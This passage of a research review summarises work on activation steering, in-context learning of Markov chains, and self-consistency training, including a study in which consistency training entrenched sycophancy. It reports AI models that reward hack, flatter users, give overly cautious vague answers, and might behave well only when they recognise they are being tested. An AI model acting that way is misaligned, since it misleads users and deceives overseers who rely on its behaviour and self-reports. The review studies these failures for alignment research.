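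That last use also partly answers the objection from prompting. An instruction to be honest is of limited use when a model has been trained not to confess, or when an attacker controls the prompt. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of steering's poor record against prompting to low-quality training data and badly chosen layers. However, they mainly compare their results with unsteered models and earlier steering results, so they do not establish that steering would beat a well-written counterinstruction where one is possible.

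Raj tested CAA vectors against random vectors of the same length, a control that the 2024 tests lacked. Across 109 steering settings, CAA vectors raised the probability of the intended multiple-choice answer on new questions by an average of 0.124, while the random vectors had almost no effect. So even if CAA has weaknesses in free text, its multiple-choice effects do not come from merely disturbing the model.

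### The paper's influence

Wu and colleagues show the clearest sign of influence. Their introduction cites the 2024 paper and one by Braun and colleagues for the point that existing tests covered few methods on a very small scale, and they present their benchmark as the remedy. But scale is not one of the 2024 paper's four properties, and that paper's own test was also small. Wu and colleagues added the comparison with prompting.

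Other citations provide less support for the critique. Gao and colleagues list the four properties accurately but describe them as complementary to their own work on answer labels. Xu and colleagues include the paper in a long list of research on activation steering. Herbster and colleagues cite it as showing that tests with a single exchange overestimate steering, but Pres and colleagues argued about answer formats and did not compare short conversations with long ones.

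Im and Li, Raj, and Hundia and colleagues do not cite the paper, so their evidence about multiple choice and free text appears to be independent of it. Hundia and colleagues do have a link to the same lab, because they choose layers using a measure from a 2025 paper that Krueger coauthored.

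## What do his papers on in-context learning and self-consistency argue?

Pres also coauthored a paper arguing that in-context learning, the way models learn from their prompts, is a mix of several methods, and that training conditions determine which one dominates. He co-led another paper proposing that developers change training to account for how consistent a model's answers to related questions are.

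### Learning a Markov chain from the prompt

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to continue sequences from Markov chains, a task simple enough that they could write down the main ways of solving it. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Their chains had 10 states, so a 10-by-10 table of transition probabilities describes each chain completely.

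The researchers generated between 4 and 2,048 random chains and used them to train a two-layer transformer, a tiny version of the network used in language models. Each training sequence contained 512 states from one chain, without a label identifying the chain. They tested the model on both the training chains and new ones. To do well on a new chain, the model has to infer that chain's probabilities from the sequence in its prompt.

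Park and colleagues described four algorithms for the task. The model can count either single states or transitions from one state to the next. It can then estimate the chain's probabilities from the counts, which they call inference, or use the counts to recognize a likely training chain and predict from the table stored for that chain, which they call retrieval.

In the context A B A B A, where A and B are the only possible states, two of the five states are B, so single-state inference gives B a probability of 2/5. Transition inference uses only what follows A, the last state. B has followed A twice, and A has never followed A. The formula adds one to each count so that unseen transitions keep some probability, which gives B a probability of (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 3/4.

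Retrieval also depends on the training chains. Suppose there were two, equally common: one switches state 90% of the time and the other 10%. Both spend half their time in each state, so single-state retrieval cannot tell them apart and averages their predictions. But four switches in a row are 6,561 times as likely under the first chain, so transition retrieval relies almost entirely on that one. The probabilities of B are then:

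| | Single states | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Retrieval | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Transition retrieval makes the best prediction when the sequence comes from one of the two training chains. On a new chain that switches 60% of the time, its prediction settles at 0.90, while that of transition inference gets closer to 0.60 as the context grows.

### Why generalization can fade

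Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the trained model's predictions almost perfectly. In the example, a model with a weight of 0.7 on transition inference and 0.3 on transition retrieval would give B a probability of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.795. When they added four arbitrary predictors to the average, these received almost no weight.

A good fit does not prove that the model runs four separate algorithms. However, weights fitted only to the training chains also predicted when performance on new chains would rise and fall. The model did slightly better on new chains than predicted, so it may use a somewhat different mix of the algorithms there.

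The model came to rely on retrieval when it was trained on few chains. With many chains, transition inference appeared abruptly after several hundred steps. At intermediate numbers, such as 64 chains, transition inference appeared but then slowly gave way to transition retrieval, and the model got worse on new chains even as it kept improving on the training chains.

Training rewards accuracy only on the training chains. Retrieval can use their exact probabilities, while inference has to estimate them from a limited sequence. But the model takes longer to learn retrieval, probably because it has to store the tables. Inference therefore dominates until retrieval becomes accurate enough to lower the training error further.

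In one test, the researchers gave a model the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2. When transition inference dominated, the model continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After more training, it followed the most similar training chain instead, and its accuracy fell to one third. The effects of changing the model's capacity also fit the explanation. Shrinking the layers that seem to store the chains let transition inference appear with 32 training chains, while a model four times as wide needed 1,024.

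### Pres's contribution and later evidence

According to the paper's contributions note, Park and Lubana first analyzed the model's internals, and Pres significantly expanded that analysis. He also proposed the memorization analysis and the study of attention maps at the boundaries between phases, where one algorithm replaces another. An attention map shows how much each position in the sequence draws on each earlier position.

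The memorization analysis compared the outputs of individual neurons with rows of the chains' tables. With four training chains, the average mismatch was 0.09 for those chains and 0.17 for new ones, where zero is a perfect match. With 2,048 training chains, the figures were 0.17 and 0.18. The model had apparently memorized the small set of chains but showed little sign of memorizing the large one.

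The attention maps also changed. During transition inference, the second layer focused on states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which is what counting transitions requires. During transition retrieval, it spread its attention almost evenly. At the boundary, the map looked like a blend of the two, consistent with the weighted average.

Park and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they did not intervene on the model to test what caused its predictions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy later did so in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They reproduced the four phases in a similar model, disrupted its internal connections one at a time, and identified a different circuit for each algorithm. They also found evidence that above a certain number of chains, the model cannot store them reliably and generalization lasts indefinitely.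 More varied training data might therefore prevent the fading altogether, at least in this task.

The results are harder to apply to large language models, whose training text does not come from a fixed list of Markov chains. Park and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on sequences of digits from such chains. With a simple prompt, the models' accuracy was between those of single-state and transition inference, and larger models did better. This suggests that the models use some information about order, but the researchers did not test whether the same four algorithms explain their predictions.

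### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

Lubana and Hidenori Tanaka, two of Pres's coauthors on the Markov chain study, later worked on a theory that connects in-context learning with steering. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) treat both as ways of changing a model's belief in a concept, such as a persona. They define this belief as a probability inferred from the model's behavior. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, the probability before any evidence.

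Their formula is

log-odds of the behavior = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the starting log-odds. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to the model's behavior. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, and a positive α makes each additional example count for less.

Suppose a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach 50%, because √16 = 4 cancels the −4. Steering with a strength of 1 adds 2, so four examples are enough. Near that threshold, a small change in the prompt or the steering can change the behavior a lot.

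Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using CAA and up to 128 examples for each of five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with actual ones for steering strengths left out of the fitting. The formula fails when steering is too strong, and the vectors had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. The persona tests used yes-or-no answers, so they do not show whether the formula holds for free text.

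### Comparing answers to related questions

Pres, Belinda Li and Laura Ruis are equal first authors of the position paper on self-consistency, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Pres and colleagues argue that developers miss important failures because they train and test models on one answer at a time. Suppose a model praises an essay when the user says they like it and criticizes the same essay when the user says they don't. Each review might seem reasonable on its own, but comparing them reveals sycophancy.

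The paper proposes scoring such answers together. For two related inputs x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, a consistency function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) gives a higher score to answers that fit together. In the simplest version, it is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for inconsistent ones. One way to train with it is to maximize

L(θ) + λE[φ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is the ordinary training objective, and E[φ] is the average consistency score over the answers the model might give. The number λ sets how much consistency matters.

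For sycophancy, the two inputs contain the same question but different user opinions, and φ measures whether the answers have the same meaning. Suppose two users ask whether 51 is prime. The model outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 for the user who thinks it is, and with probability 0.3 for the user who thinks it isn't. The answers match with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so E[φ] is −0.66. With λ = 0.5, this subtracts 0.33 from the objective.

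A model that always says 51 is prime gets a perfect consistency score, even though 51 is 3 × 17. A model that says yes half the time to both users scores −0.5, even though the users' opinions don't affect its answers. This version of φ penalizes random variation as well as sycophancy and does not reward correctness. For a question like this, checking each answer for correctness would also expose the problem. The case for comparing answers is stronger for the essay, which has no single correct review.

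The paper describes another form of consistency, in which answers don't have to be the same, but a change to one requires a related change to others. For example, if a model learns that a museum opened in 1990, it should also stop saying that people visited it in 1985.

### Matching self-descriptions to behavior

The same idea applies to a model's descriptions of its own behavior. A model might describe itself as refusing requests for discriminatory content and then write some when a user asks. Developers can train it to describe its behavior more accurately or to behave as it describes. An accurate description of bad behavior helps an auditor but does not make the model safer.

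In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues tried both approaches. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of biased coins and then had to state each coin's probability of heads. Training it to make these statements fit its own flips raised their R² (where 1 is a perfect match) from 0.24 to 0.64 on coins not used in that training. A model trained instead on the true probabilities of the other coins did about as well, at 0.62.

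In another experiment, the model wrote rules for when it would refuse a request. Training the rules to match its behavior raised a separate model's success in predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behavior to match the rules cut the failure rate on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests. The second result depends on the model having written good rules.

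### Objections and replies

One objection is that training for consistency can have trivial solutions, such as a model that avoids contradicting itself by giving only vague or overly cautious answers. In response, the position paper proposes combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behavior. The ordinary training is then essential, because it has to reward useful and correct answers.

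Consistency might also make a model less flexible, for example if it gave a child and a doctor the same explanation of an illness. Pres and colleagues accept that this could hurt performance on some tasks and say that researchers still need to find out when. They do not want perfectly consistent models, and φ can allow appropriate differences. They also argue that losing some accuracy may be worthwhile in high-stakes settings if a model can explain its behavior reliably.

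A more serious concern is that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a self-model, a general representation of what it is and how it tends to act. This might help it recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee and might report a deceptive intention. They still call for tests of deception and situational awareness, and acknowledge that consistent behavior and explanations do not guarantee honesty. Their reply works only if the training covers situations in which the model would behave badly. Otherwise, the model could learn to give a consistent account of its behavior under observation.

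### When consistency makes a model worse

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested how consistency training affects models that already behave badly. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four failures, producing 108 flawed models. They then applied seven forms of consistency training and compared the failure rates before and after, in 602 runs.

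Five of the methods had the model generate its own training examples, for instance by choosing its most confident answer or revising a draft. The other two used pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. One method trained the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trained it to have the same activations on both. The table shows how often the failure decreased across methods and, for the two paired-prompt methods, the average change in its rate in percentage points.

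| Failure | Runs with a decrease | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after narrow training) | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in data | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic failures and reinforces stable ones. The sycophantic models followed a regular pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. Training each model on its own most likely answers, without selecting or revising them, also tended to reduce reward hacking but did not increase sycophancy. Some of the reduction in reward hacking may therefore come from retraining models on their own output rather than from consistency.

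The increase in sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. Among the Llama models, it averaged 19.8 percentage points in base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and was close to zero in instruction-tuned ones. Earlier studies had reduced sycophancy with the paired-prompt methods, but they started with ordinary models whose answers to neutral prompts were usually sound. Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic answers even to neutral prompts, so the training reproduced that sycophancy.

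This is a problem for the position paper's sycophancy example, because φ rewards agreement between answers even if both are bad. Pres and colleagues cite the finding but do not discuss how to prevent the problem. Their proposal to add ordinary training might help, but Africa and Mani did not test that combination directly. When Africa and Mani selected answers with a separate reward model, sycophancy still increased, so an outside score is not enough if it also favors agreeable answers.
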